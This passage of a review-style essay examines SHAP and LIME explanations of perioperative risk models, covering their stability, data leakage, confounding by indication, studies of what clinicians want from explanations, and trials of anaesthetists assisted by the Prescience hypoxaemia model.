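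Brankovic and colleagues found that SHAP values changed fairly little when models were retrained in their two hospital data sets, but differed more between types of model. They compared the signs of SHAP values from a neural network and from boosted trees. For deterioration, the agreement was 0.99 for the leading feature, 0.86 for the top five and 0.58 for all features. For readmission, it was 0.97, 0.75 and 0.41. The choice of model could therefore affect whether a less important feature appeared to raise or lower a patient's risk.

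Choices about the training data can also change explanations. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* compared lung cancer models trained with different proportions of cases. As cases became rarer, LIME's top ten features overlapped less with those for a model trained on balanced data. Developers of surgical models sometimes balance their training data because complications are rare, and this result suggests that balancing may change the explanations. It doesn't show which explanation is wrong, since the models may have learned different things.

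Explanations can also change with how the software represents a measurement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical features into bands. In one condition with three bands, SHAP values typically changed by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. Some explanations changed substantially although the prediction hardly did, but the top features stayed in place. With five or more bands, LIME explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same data. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each case to reduce this variation between runs, which makes the chart for one model more stable but does not reduce differences between models.

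### Explanations of wrong predictions

SHAP and LIME explain a prediction whether it is right or wrong. Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman (2022) demonstrated this in *PERFEX* with a random forest trained on artificial data with two features and two overlapping classes. The model was 76% accurate overall but only 51% accurate in one region of the data. Within that region, they selected cases in which the model gave the wrong class a score of at least 0.8. Both SHAP and LIME rated one feature much more important than the other, so a doctor would have seen a confident prediction with a clear reason for it.

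A chart can help clinicians detect some errors. If a faulty sensor reports a mean pressure of 40 mmHg, the model may predict a high risk, and a long bar for low blood pressure shows the anaesthetist which reading to check. But if nobody has recorded a large blood loss, the model may predict a low risk, and the chart will have no bar for the missing information. The match with alert triggers in the Australian study does not show how often explanations expose mistakes, because the researchers included only correct predictions. Krishna and colleagues note that developers can also build models to produce misleading explanations.

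Walraven and colleagues propose explaining a model's performance as well as its predictions. Their method divides past cases into groups by simple conditions, such as a range of values for one feature, and reports the model's accuracy in each group. A clinician could then see when the model does poorly for patients like the one being treated, which a SHAP chart does not show. The method needs a lot of data. They calculate that estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 cases per group. Lin and colleagues had 616 patients for their hip-fracture model, too few for two groups of that size.

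## What explanations have revealed about perioperative models

Feature attributions describe a model and are most dependable for finding its faults. In surgical research, explanations have revealed an outcome included among a model's inputs, an error in a hospital's records, and predictions that depended on which hospital the patient was in. Developers have also read the same charts as advice about patients, assuming that a feature that raises the predicted risk should be changed. That conclusion requires causal evidence, which attributions do not provide.

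### An outcome among the inputs

Dagli and colleagues used a US surgical registry to predict which patients would need another operation after a wound infection, within 30 days of a lumbar microdiscectomy (removal of part of a slipped disc in the lower back). The model had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.996. Gujral (2025), in *Utilizing the ACS NSQIP Database to Develop a Novel Artificial Intelligence Model*, presented the project as a way to sort patients by risk more accurately and guide surgical strategy.

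Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in a *Letter to the editor*, pointed out that the leading feature in the model's SHAP chart, by far, was whether the patient had any postoperative infection. The outcome was reoperation following an infection, so every patient with the outcome had an infection by definition. They then tried a rule that simply predicted reoperation for everyone with an infection. It correctly flagged all 462 patients with the outcome and wrongly flagged 597 of the 79,408 others (0.75%), which gives an AUROC of 0.996, the same as the full model's.

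Clinicians cannot use this rule before surgery, because no patient has a postoperative infection yet. After infections appear, the rule cannot separate the 44% of infected patients who had a reoperation from the rest, because it gives the same answer for all 1,059. Yan and colleagues suggest refitting the model with only the information available by the end of the operation, or restricting it to infected patients.

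The SHAP chart seems to have been faithful to the model, but the developers published it without treating its longest bar as a warning. The problem may have been missed because a surgeon would expect infection to top a list of reasons for reoperation. Readers found the fault by asking when the hospital would have recorded the infection.

Other models have similar timing problems. *A Machine Learning-Based Online Prediction Tool for Predicting Short-Term Postoperative Outcomes* describes an earlier model of readmission after spinal surgery, whose most important features included complications that occurred after discharge. Its AUROC was 0.806 with every variable, and 0.690 for a second version that used only information known before readmission. Even the second version relied heavily on length of stay and discharge destination, which a surgeon doesn't know when planning the operation. Magouliotis,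 Sicouri and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* that cardiac surgery models also differ in timing, with some using only preoperative data and others adding measurements from during or just after the operation.

Developers can also catch a leak before they publish. In an example from outside surgery, *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease* reports suspiciously high SHAP values for a text feature containing phrases such as "wheeze present", which came close to stating the diagnosis. The researchers removed the feature but warn that SHAP cannot rule out other leaks. If five features each leak a little of the outcome, SHAP divides the credit among them and none of them looks suspicious.

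### Errors in operating theatre records

In their paper on tree-based models, Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to look for faults in a model that predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating theatre. Their data covered 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and treated the next three as a simulated deployment.

Once the true duration was known, one study divided the model's error among the features, rather than the predicted duration. A feature with a negative value made the prediction more accurate, and one with a positive value made it less accurate. Plotting these values over time shows when a feature stops improving the predictions.

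As a test, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but the plot for room 6 changed abruptly at that point. They also found an unplanned problem when the general anaesthesia feature briefly began to increase the error, which they traced to a temporary configuration fault in the electronic record. A third plot showed that the feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, at first improved the predictions but gradually came to worsen them, because new technology and staffing had changed how long procedures to treat it took.

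I think finding the record fault is SHAP's most convincing practical success in this field, because the fault was real and the hospital had not noticed it. But the technique used to find it requires the true outcome, so it helps the people who maintain a model but not an anaesthetist deciding whether to believe today's prediction.

Shortcuts in images are easier to recognise. *Mitigating Biases in Surgical Operating Rooms with Geometry* (2025) used Grad-CAM maps to examine networks that identify theatre staff in simulated operations. The networks relied on distinctive glasses and on street shoes visible beneath the gowns, which would not reliably identify the same people in another hospital.

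### What drove the hypoxaemia predictions

Besides its five-minute warnings, Prescience predicts before the operation whether the patient will become hypoxaemic at any point during it. Lundberg and colleagues found that differences between the two hospitals drove these initial predictions. One hospital was a major trauma centre, and they considered its injured patients more prone to hypoxaemia.

Using the hospital as a feature can improve accuracy at those two sites, but it would not help at a third. It also provides little information about an individual, so a healthy woman having a minor operation at the trauma centre could get a higher predicted risk partly because of the injured patients treated there. Once the operation was under way, the hospital became an unimportant feature, presumably because the monitoring data reflected whatever had made its patients different.

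The strongest real-time feature was recent oxygen saturation. To compare this with clinical judgement, the researchers trained a second model to imitate anaesthetists' unaided risk estimates and calculated which features influenced its output. Saturation had much less influence in the second model, about as much as exhaled carbon dioxide and peak ventilator pressure.

This does not show that anaesthetists neglect saturation. Three of the four who answered a survey named it as a warning sign, and it came top of their combined list. The model imitating them also learned from only 523 moments during surgery, and saturation had been at least 95% for the ten minutes before each one. A measurement that varies so little can do little to distinguish cases. If Prescience's averages cover a wider range of saturations, some of the difference comes from the choice of cases.

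Before surgery, the anaesthetists ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth, but neither was important in Prescience. The researchers attribute this to poor recording of both conditions in the electronic records. The absence of a bar for asthma therefore does not mean that asthma is harmless.

### From controllable features to preventable events

Lundberg and colleagues estimate that Prescience could help US anaesthetists foresee 2.4 million more episodes of hypoxaemia a year. They add that a large portion of these episodes may be preventable, because 20% of the predicted risk comes from drugs and settings the anaesthetist controls. The 20% figure does not support that conclusion, although the conclusion may still be true.

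A share of the predicted risk is different from a share of the patients. Among 100 patients who become hypoxaemic, controllable features could account for an average of 20% of the predicted risk in different ways. If they supply a fifth of every patient's risk, correcting them might leave all 100 hypoxaemic, because the other four-fifths remains. If low tidal volume accounts for all of the risk in 20 patients and none of it in the other 80, correcting it might prevent 20 episodes.

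Even for one patient, the benefit depends on whether the association is causal. In the Prescience display described earlier, a low tidal volume multiplies the patient's odds by 1.4, and her total odds are 2.4 times the typical level. If the low volume causes the extra risk, correcting it would lower her odds to about 1.7 times the typical level. When the risk is low, that means roughly 29% fewer episodes among patients like her. If the low volume is only a sign of stiff or injured lungs, forcing in more air might achieve nothing or do harm.

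The researchers checked whether the SHAP bars describe the model. They replaced one group of features at a time with typical values and compared the change in the model's output with the SHAP value. The two agreed well, with an R² of 0.92 for exhaled carbon dioxide and 0.81 for inspired oxygen. Changing an input therefore changes the model's output by about as much as the bar indicates, but this check cannot show whether changing the ventilator settings would have that effect on the patient.

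A bar may give an anaesthetist little guidance on what to do. For example, Prescience predicts a higher risk when exhaled carbon dioxide is below 35 mmHg. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including inadequate ventilation, a blocked airway, chronic lung disease and excessive ventilation. An anaesthetist would increase ventilation if it were inadequate and reduce it if it were excessive, but the bar would look the same in both cases.

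Anaesthetists can prevent hypoxaemia through actions that are not among the model's features, such as repositioning a breathing tube, so the 20% is not an upper limit on prevention either.

A treatment choice that looks modifiable can also be a proxy for the kind of patient who receives it. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals key surgical parameters* found that the choice between robot-assisted and open surgery was a dominant predictor of outcomes after prostate removal, but the two groups already differed in age and tumour grade. The paper therefore presents the finding as a source of hypotheses, not as a reason to switch patients to the other operation.

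### The inspired-oxygen curve

Lundberg and colleagues also plotted how predicted risk changes with the oxygen concentration the patient breathes. Their partial dependence plot averages the individual conditional expectation curves of many patients. Predicted risk was higher below 40% oxygen, and they suggest that the routine practice of giving about 30% may be harmful. It also rose at high concentrations, which they say could reflect confounding, where something else influences both the treatment and the outcome.

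The explanation for the high end is convincing. Suppose two patients both have a saturation of 96%, but one is breathing 30% oxygen and the other 90%. The second needs far more oxygen to reach the same level, so her lungs are probably working less well. A model that receives both measurements should give her a higher risk, but turning down her oxygen would still be dangerous.

The low end of the curve should be read with the same caution. Anaesthetists may give less oxygen mainly to patients with healthy lungs, which would make low concentrations look safer than they are. They also limit oxygen during laser airway surgery because of the fire risk, and this surgery can itself interfere with breathing, which would make low concentrations look more dangerous than they are. The researchers adjusted for the other recorded features but acknowledge that some confounding may remain. It seems inconsistent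 to suspect confounding only where the curve conflicts with physiology and to draw lessons for practice from the rest of it.

### Female sex and a fixed pressure threshold

In the Washington model of recovery-room hypotension, the three features with the largest average SHAP values were the type of procedure, the patient's sex and vasopressor infusions during surgery. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, mostly by narrowing blood vessels.

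Diastolic pressure, the lowest pressure between heartbeats, was the most predictive blood pressure measurement in all three phases of the anaesthetic. Eight of the 25 most important features were summaries of it, compared with five for mean pressure and two for systolic. This may be partly because the model predicts low mean pressure, and the mean is roughly two-thirds diastolic and one-third systolic. A 9 mmHg fall in diastolic pressure lowers the mean by about 6 mmHg, while the same fall in systolic pressure lowers it by about 3 mmHg. The ranking is not a reason to treat diastolic pressure in preference to the mean.

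Palla and colleagues had not expected female sex to raise the predicted risk so strongly. One anaesthetist who gave feedback said the model seemed to overpredict minor hypotension in teenagers and younger women whose blood pressure was normal for their age and who needed no treatment.

Using a single threshold to define hypotension could explain both observations. Suppose a young woman's usual mean pressure is 80 mmHg and an older man's is 95. After surgery both fall by the same 20%, hers to 64 and his to 76. If the threshold is 65, only she counts as hypotensive. A model trained on many such patients would learn that women become hypotensive more often, and SHAP would correctly show that the model uses sex.

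In that case, the predictions for young women could be well calibrated, so "overpredict" would be the wrong word. The problem would be the label, which counts as hypotension a pressure the anaesthetist would not treat. Changing the definition of hypotension might help, but recalibrating the model would not.

The threshold may be only part of the explanation. Women and men have different operations, and anaesthetists may dose them differently. Staff may also tolerate a pressure of 63 in a healthy young woman but treat an older man before his pressure falls that low, which would add to the recorded difference between the sexes. Palla and colleagues report that the model performed similarly across groups defined by age, race and several other factors, but they do not list sex among them.

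Comparing predicted and observed risks among younger women would help to settle this. So would retraining the model with hypotension defined as a fall from each patient's usual pressure, to see whether the effect of sex shrinks. I think the threshold probably explains part of the effect, but we can't tell how large a part from one anaesthetist's remark.

### When prevented events count as negatives

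The Washington label also depends on treatment, because hypotension that treatment prevents is recorded as no hypotension. Suppose 100 patients leave theatre with a vasopressor infusion running, and 40 of them would become hypotensive without it. The infusion prevents 30 of those cases, so only 10 are recorded. Among another 100 patients, who have no infusion, 12 become hypotensive. A model trained on these figures would predict a risk of 10% for the first group and 12% for the second.

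The treatment looks protective, and in this example it is. But a recovery team could misread the 10% as the patient's risk without treatment and stop the infusion, which would raise her risk to 40%.

A feature can also look protective because of treatment that accompanies it. Patients with an arterial line might have fewer recorded episodes of hypotension because nurses see pressure start to fall and act sooner. The line would then get a negative SHAP value, although measuring pressure does not raise it. Frequent readings could also increase the count, because they catch brief falls that a reading every 15 minutes would miss. The sign of the SHAP value would depend on which effect was larger.

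Lundberg and colleagues recognised the same difficulty with hypoxaemia. They cite earlier work showing that a model can learn when an anaesthetist is likely to step in, and therefore predict a low risk for a patient who still needs treatment. Removing treated cases from the training data is one remedy, but they could not identify every intervention or tell which ones had prevented an episode. They instead treated the output as the risk under usual care, and they argue that the explanations let anaesthetists see when a prediction depends on their own actions.

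This could work for a drug with its own bar, but it is less likely to work when the intervention is missing from the record. For example, if an alarming reading nearly always prompts the anaesthetist to adjust the breathing tube, few patients with that reading become hypoxaemic. The reading then gets a small bar, and the chart doesn't show that the tube was adjusted.

### How a helpful drug can get a positive SHAP value

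Anaesthetists give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is already unstable, so a vasopressor can be both a sign of danger and a protection against it. The invented figures below cover 1,000 patients and assume that the drug alone causes the difference in risk within each row.

| Patients | Hypotensive with vasopressor | Hypotensive without vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 48 of 160 (30%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
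| Stable | 2 of 40 (5%) | 76 of 760 (10%) |
| All | 50 of 200 (25%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |

The drug lowers the risk of hypotension in both stable and unstable patients. But most patients who receive it are unstable, so overall they become hypotensive about twice as often as patients who don't receive it, an effect called confounding by indication.

Suppose a model's only input is whether the patient received a vasopressor. It predicts a 25% risk for a patient who did, compared with an average of 14.6%, so the drug gets a SHAP value of +10.4 percentage points. This value accurately describes the model, but an anaesthetist who took it as advice and withheld the drug from an unstable patient would raise that patient's risk from 30% to 50%.

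A second model, which also receives a perfect measure of instability, predicts 30% for an unstable patient on the drug. With independent replacement, instability gets +25.7 points and the vasopressor gets −10.3. The vasopressor's bar has changed direction because the model has one more input, although the drug and the patients are the same.

Real models fall somewhere between the two, and adding blood pressure readings may not be enough to correct the sign. If two patients leave theatre with a mean pressure of 70 mmHg and only one needs an infusion to maintain it, that patient is probably less stable. A model could reasonably predict a higher risk for her, even though the infusion keeps her pressure at 70.

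### The evidence an action would need

Some responses to a prediction need no causal explanation. If a well-calibrated model predicts a high risk of hypotension, measuring the patient's blood pressure more often makes sense whether or not the vasopressor or her sex is a cause. Staff must also be able to treat a fall once they find it.

Justifying a change to a drug or ventilator setting requires more evidence than an explanation of a model's prediction provides. Researchers have to specify the patients and the options being compared, such as continuing an infusion into recovery or stopping it at the end of surgery. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning similar patients to the two options, so that the reasons for treatment cannot differ systematically between the groups. Palla and colleagues cite a 2017 trial of roughly this design, in which Futier and colleagues compared individualised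 with standard blood pressure management in high-risk surgical patients.

Without a trial, researchers could compare similar patients who happened to receive different treatment. They would need a record, made before treatment, of whatever led the anaesthetist to treat. Adjusting for blood pressure after treatment would be a mistake, because the drug works by raising it, so the adjustment would remove some of the drug's benefit from the comparison. They would also need to count harms and outcomes such as kidney injury, since a drug can raise blood pressure above 65 mmHg without protecting the organs.

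Lundberg and colleagues call for trials of Prescience during live operations. Comparing anaesthetists with and without the system would test whether it improves their performance. Researchers would have to randomise tidal volume to learn whether a higher one prevents hypoxaemia in patients whose explanation charts show a long bar for it.

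## What surgeons and anaesthetists want from an explanation

Several groups building surgical prediction systems have shown clinicians a prototype and asked what would make it useful. The answers are good evidence of how clinicians read these displays, but weaker evidence of what they do in practice, because a surgeon who asks for a chart may never open it.

### Interface studies in Florida and St. Louis

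*Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 surgeons and four anaesthetists at the University of Florida about MySurgeryRisk, which uses a patient's electronic record to predict nine complications of surgery. Eleven of the surgeons were still in training. In each of the 11 sessions, participants first explained how they would assess a 67-year-old smoker with diabetes who was about to have part of his pancreas removed. The researchers then used invented patient data to demonstrate a prototype that displayed the nine risks and the outcomes of similar past patients.

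The participants liked the coloured flags and being able to open a complication to see which data contributed to the prediction, but they found the pages crowded. They wanted to know which variables the model used, how much weight each carried, and what happened when a result was missing or out of date. Their most common suggestion was a personal dashboard comparing predicted complications with those their own patients had. The team planned to test an updated interface by asking clinicians to think aloud while using it.

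Two other studies come from Washington University in St. Louis. In *Integrating machine learning predictions for perioperative risk management* (2023), Abraham, Bartek and colleagues showed 17 clinicians (surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and critical care physicians) a display for the handover from theatre to intensive care. It gave the predicted risks of five complications, including delirium and kidney injury, and the risk factors. The predictions agreed with the clinicians' own rankings. The clinicians asked for modifiable risks, ways to reduce them, and something that would help them trust the models.

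*User-Centered Design of a Machine Learning Dashboard for Prediction of Postoperative Complications* (Fritz, Pugazenthi and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-stage study with 25 anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists. In focus groups and a card-sorting exercise, participants said that preventable risks mattered more to them than risks they couldn't change. When they then assessed simulated patients using a static mock-up, they found the predictions helpful but wanted to know how to act on them. Finally, the researchers put a working prototype into the electronic record. Participants still had problems with its presentation and functions, but gave it an average of 82.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ease-of-use questionnaire.

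That score shows that the dashboard was easy to use. It could have been just as high if the predictions had been wrong, since simulated patients never develop complications. The three studies included at most 62 clinicians at two universities, and people who volunteer to help design a tool may like it more than their colleagues would. None of the studies measured patient outcomes, and Fritz and colleagues name this as the next step.

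A much larger survey from China found similar preferences. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction model to clinical decision support*, a preprint, analysed 2,401 questionnaires from anaesthesia professionals after developing a prototype in three rounds of focus groups. Respondents generally preferred a direct display of risk, modifiable risk factors, advice on what to do, and a tool inside the systems they already use. The survey's size makes it unlikely that the American requests were just local. But respondents could choose features without giving anything up, so the survey can't show which ones they would sacrifice screen space or time for.

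### Risk factors that clinicians can change

Participants in all four studies asked for something they could act on. One Florida surgeon wanted to see what was behind a high risk, to judge whether delaying the operation and treating the problem would lower it. Another participant wanted to know what would happen if the patient stopped smoking.

Changing the entry from "smoker" to "non-smoker" and rerunning the model would answer the smoking question only literally. The new number would reflect the outcomes of patients recorded as non-smokers, many of whom never smoked, but the man in the Florida case has smoked for 30 years and might stop for a few weeks before surgery. So clinicians are asking for causal evidence, which feature attributions cannot supply.

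A chart that shows only the factors clinicians can change is easier to act on, but it doesn't explain the prediction if most of the patient's predicted risk comes from age. Cai and colleagues chose a more promising design, which shows how much each factor contributes to the risk and gives separate recommendations informed by evidence, so clinicians don't have to infer what to do from the length of a bar.

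### Timing, workflow and the amount of detail

The Florida participants make most of their decisions about planned surgery at or before a clinic visit, typically two to four weeks before the operation. One anaesthetist said a prediction that arrived later could mean phoning a patient to take back an offer of surgery. Nearly everyone wanted the tool inside Epic, the hospital's record system.

The American College of Surgeons' risk calculator requires the user to type in 20 patient characteristics, so participants mostly used it for patients they already thought were at high risk. They used it to confirm their suspicion and to get a number to show the patient. A model that runs automatically could also flag high-risk patients they had not suspected.

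The participants did not want MySurgeryRisk to recommend for or against an operation. One focus group gave a good technical reason. The model was trained only on patients who had surgery, so it has no information about how patients fare without an operation. No SHAP chart would reveal this gap, because the chart shows how the model uses its data, which include no patients who went without surgery.

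Participants wanted a less crowded screen but also more detail about each variable. Designers usually meet both wishes by showing a summary first and more detail on request. *A Perioperative Care Display for Understanding High Acuity Patients* describes such a tool for the anaesthetists at Vanderbilt University Hospital who assign staff to the next day's operations. The first design gave each patient an icon of nine squares showing the severity of problems in different organ systems. It looked useful for one patient, but a list of icons overwhelmed the users. The final design has a single flag for complex patients, a one-sentence summary when the pointer rests on the case, and a full report after a click. The flag follows fixed rules and only a few anaesthetists do this job, so the study is better evidence of how much information people can use at a glance than of how to explain a model.

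The right amount of detail also depends on the reader. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence-Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level display for intensive care, tried with four doctors and four nurses. The first level warned of unusual inputs and stated how certain the output was, and the second added feature importance and rules. Both groups liked the first level. The doctors found the second useful, while the nurses found it too detailed. With only four people in each group, the difference may come from the individuals rather than their professions. The order of the levels still seems right, because a hurried clinician who reads only the first will see a warning that the prediction may be unreliable.

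### Reading SHAP displays in cardiology and intensive care

The closest look at how clinicians read a SHAP chart comes from cardiology, an adjacent setting. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All 15 saw the same patient, whose risk of worsening heart failure a model had predicted from seven blood measurements. They compared a SHAP bar chart with a counterfactual explanation, which lists changes to the inputs that would change the prediction, and an Anchors explanation, which gives a short rule, here using two blood measurements.

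Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and many praised its bars and colours for giving a quick overview. Yet seven were unsure at some point what the values meant, and several found the axis labels and units unclear, even though the researchers had briefly introduced each explanation. After a short clarification, most called the chart intuitive, but they could still have been misreading it. Nobody tested whether they could say, for example, if a bar showed a change in odds or in percentage points. Nine also spoke favourably of SHAP as a source of information about the prediction's accuracy, which a SHAP chart does not show.

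Some participants asked for normal ranges on the chart. These would help, but they make a different comparison from the SHAP bars. Suppose a patient's creatinine is 130 µmol/L, the upper limit of normal is 105, and the background patients, who all have heart failure, average 150. If the model's predicted risk rises steadily with creatinine, the SHAP bar would show her result lowering the risk, while the laboratory range would mark it as high. Both would be correct, so the display would need to explain that the bar compares her with other heart failure patients and the range compares her with healthy people.

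Others wanted to see trends, since a steep rise in a blood test can matter more than its latest value. If the model receives only the latest value, however, a trend line beside the bar may be clinically useful but is not part of the explanation, because the model never used the trend.

Six participants at first misread the counterfactual table's separate scenarios as a sequence over time. A cardiologist objected sharply to the table, fearing that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt an inappropriate blood transfusion.

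Researchers have also compared ways of drawing SHAP values over time, again outside surgery. They trained a model on data from 4,608 intensive care patients to predict the need for intubation (placing a breathing tube) from ten variables over seven hours. In an online survey, 206 clinicians recruited through the platform Prolific answered comprehension questions and rated a force plot, a bar chart and a heat map. The heat map scored highest for perceived usefulness and fit with clinical work. The comparison can help a designer choose between these displays, but because all three showed SHAP values, it can't show whether any of them is better than the predicted risk alone.

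### When two explanations conflict

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care how they would respond to such disagreement. Intensive care is another adjacent setting, though it resembles anaesthesia in its monitoring and urgency. The interviews used two real cases in which a model had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. For one patient, one method ranked first the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the other method did not include it among its three factors. For the other patient, both methods included the trigger but ranked it differently.

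The conflict did not trouble the participants much. Three said that different evidence could lead to the same decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said they would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because staff would still have to find out what was wrong.

This is a sensible attitude to an alert meant mainly to send someone to the bedside. It would be riskier if the explanation influenced the treatment. Suppose a model predicts low blood pressure, and one chart points to blood loss and another to the anaesthetic drugs. An anaesthetist who acted on the wrong chart might give a vasopressor to a patient who needed blood.

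Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians may tolerate some disagreement as long as the prediction is accurate and the explanations make clinical sense. But clinicians at the bedside don't yet know whether the prediction is accurate, and finding out is one of the main reasons they look at an explanation. The two cases could not test this because both predictions were right. The researchers call for studies of predictions that conflict with clinicians' expectations.

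The researchers also propose that explanations matter most when a tool is new and matter less as clinicians gain experience with it. Eleven of the 14 participants said that trust grows with repeated use and accurate predictions. But the study interviewed people about a prototype and did not follow them as they used it, so it could not test this proposal.

### Agreement with expectations as a reason for trust

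Clinicians in these interviews repeatedly said they trusted explanations that matched their own thinking. Twelve of the 14 Australian participants linked trust to such a match, and one senior doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Ten of the 15 German participants said the SHAP chart agreed with their clinical judgement. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) had earlier reported a similar view among ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital, all of whom wanted a model to align with "expectations and clinical presentation".

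An explanation can also seem pointless when it agrees with what clinicians already know. Ten of the German participants criticised the Anchors rule as too simple or too obvious, and the internist complained that they already knew it. Participants did not criticise the SHAP chart in this way, even though its most prominent factor, a blood marker of heart strain, was the one a cardiologist would have guessed.

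The best argument for relying on agreement is that clinicians' expectations contain knowledge. A model that predicts kidney injury from kidney disease and blood loss is more likely to be sound than one that predicts it from the day of the week. Clinicians can also recognise a good reason without having thought of it first. Suppose an anaesthetist expects a low risk, the model predicts a high one, and the chart highlights an anti-inflammatory painkiller she had overlooked. The explanation fits what she knows about kidneys and still changes her mind. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that clinicians wanted to see the important features especially when a prediction differed from their own judgement. A senior doctor in the Australian study likewise said they would think again if given a plausible explanation.

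Faulty models often produce familiar explanations too. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 models are sound and 200 are faulty, and that the expected factor tops the chart for 90% of the sound models and 60% of the faulty ones. Of the 840 models whose charts match expectations, 720 are sound, or 86%, compared with 80% of all the models. Half of the 160 models whose charts don't match are also sound. With these invented figures, a match should raise a clinician's trust only slightly, while a mismatch is a strong reason to check the model, though not to reject it. Seeing many matching charts from one model doesn't help much either, because a fault can produce the same plausible bar every time, as it would have in the model that predicted reoperation from postoperative infections.

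Trust based on agreement is also least useful when the clinician and the model disagree, which is when the model could help most. For example, an anaesthetist and a model might disagree about 20 of 100 patients, with the model right about 12 of them. She would be right about eight of the 20 if she always kept to her own view, and about 12 if she always followed the model. An explanation that helped her tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones could take her above 12. If she trusted the model only when it agreed with her, she would stay at eight, even if she liked the charts for the other 80 patients.

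Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which physicians consistently estimated lower risks than the MySurgeryRisk algorithm, which predicted every type of complication except cardiovascular ones better than they did. Physicians who trusted the algorithm only when it agreed with them might therefore dismiss its warnings when they had underestimated the risk.

Clinicians have a stronger case for expecting a model to agree with them about how the body works than about how high a particular patient's risk is. An anaesthetist can reasonably ask whether a reason makes physiological sense, but she should be more careful about treating her first estimate of the risk as the standard the model has to meet.

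A model's record is a better basis for trust, and clinicians asked for that as well. One Florida surgeon recalled that he or she read the published studies of the national risk calculator, found that they fitted, and decided "okay, fine, I'll use this black box". The personal dashboard that participants wanted would provide evidence that a model works only slowly. At the 3.3% rate of kidney injury in the South Korean data, a surgeon who performs 200 operations a year would see about seven cases, too few to judge whether the predicted risks are right. Some correct warnings would also look like false alarms because extra care had prevented the injury. A department could pool its surgeons' results to get larger numbers, but it would still need to record which patients received extra care because of a warning.

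## Tests of predictions and explanations together in anaesthesia

Three studies in anaesthesia compared how well clinicians predicted complications with and without a model's help. In each study, that help consisted of the predicted risk and the factors behind it, shown on the same screen.

This comparison can show whether the whole display helps, but not how much the explanation contributes. Suppose anaesthetists have an AUROC of 0.60 on their own and 0.76 with the display. With only the predicted risk, they might also have reached 0.76, in which case the explanation added nothing, or 0.70, in which case it added 0.06. They might even have reached 0.80, in which case the explanation did harm, perhaps by giving them reasons to override good predictions. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a group that sees the risk without the explanation, and none of these studies had one.

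### Prescience and the replayed operations

Lundberg and colleagues tested Prescience, their hypoxaemia model, by replaying recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists in a web browser. The results below come from their 2017 preprint, later published in a journal as Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018), *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*. The journal version's contributions statement lists five authors as having performed the web-based experiments, which suggests that the participants belonged to the research team. They may therefore have been more willing to follow Prescience than anaesthetists new to it.

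The anaesthetists estimated the risk of hypoxaemia at any point in the operation for 198 cases before surgery, and the risk in the next five minutes for 523 moments during surgery. They gave each estimate by moving a slider to a multiple of the normal acceptable risk.

When they had help, they also saw the display described earlier, in which factors of 0.75, 1.4, 1.9 and 1.2 multiply to give odds of hypoxaemia 2.4 times the typical level. Factors that raise the odds are purple, and those that lower them are green. To keep the list short, the software treats several running averages of one measurement as a single factor and labels only the largest factors.

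The 2.4 is almost the same kind of number as the one the anaesthetists had to give, so a participant could set the slider to 2.4 without looking at the pulse, the tidal volume or anything else. Her AUROC would improve, and nobody could tell from the results that she had ignored the explanation.

No anaesthetist judged the same case twice. The researchers split the cases into two halves and gave each anaesthetist help with only one half. Three of the five had help with the first half and two with the second, so any difference in difficulty between the halves should largely have cancelled out.

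With the display, the five anaesthetists' average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 before surgery and from 0.66 to 0.78 during it. The model alone reached 0.83 and 0.81. The gains are too large to be explained by chance variation in the cases. But the researchers calculated their P-values by resampling only the cases, not the anaesthetists, so they don't show how much the result would vary with five other anaesthetists.

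The assisted anaesthetists had a lower AUROC than the model, which they could have matched by copying its estimates. Lundberg and colleagues infer that an anaesthetist who moved away from the model's estimate was more likely to be wrong than right. But the lower AUROC shows only that these changes made the ranking worse overall, since a few large mistakes could outweigh many small improvements. The result is still evidence against the hope that an explanation lets clinicians tell good predictions from bad ones. If the factors had revealed enough of the model's errors, the anaesthetists could have corrected them and outperformed the model. They may still have made fewer bad changes than they would have with the risk alone, but the study could not test this.

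The cases were also unusually clear-cut. The researchers chose them so that about half of the operations included hypoxaemia and about a third of the moments came shortly before it. A moment counted as positive only if oxygen saturation had stayed at 95% or above for ten minutes and then dropped to 92% or lower within the next five. It counted as negative only if saturation stayed at 95% or above for ten minutes on either side. These rules exclude patients whose saturation sinks to 94% and recovers, who could easily set off a false alarm. They also exclude patients whose saturation was already slipping, for whom a warning is easy to give but adds little. The gain in live operations could therefore be smaller or larger than in the test. Part of the gain before surgery may not carry over to other hospitals, because the model's initial predictions relied on differences between the two hospitals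 that supplied the data.

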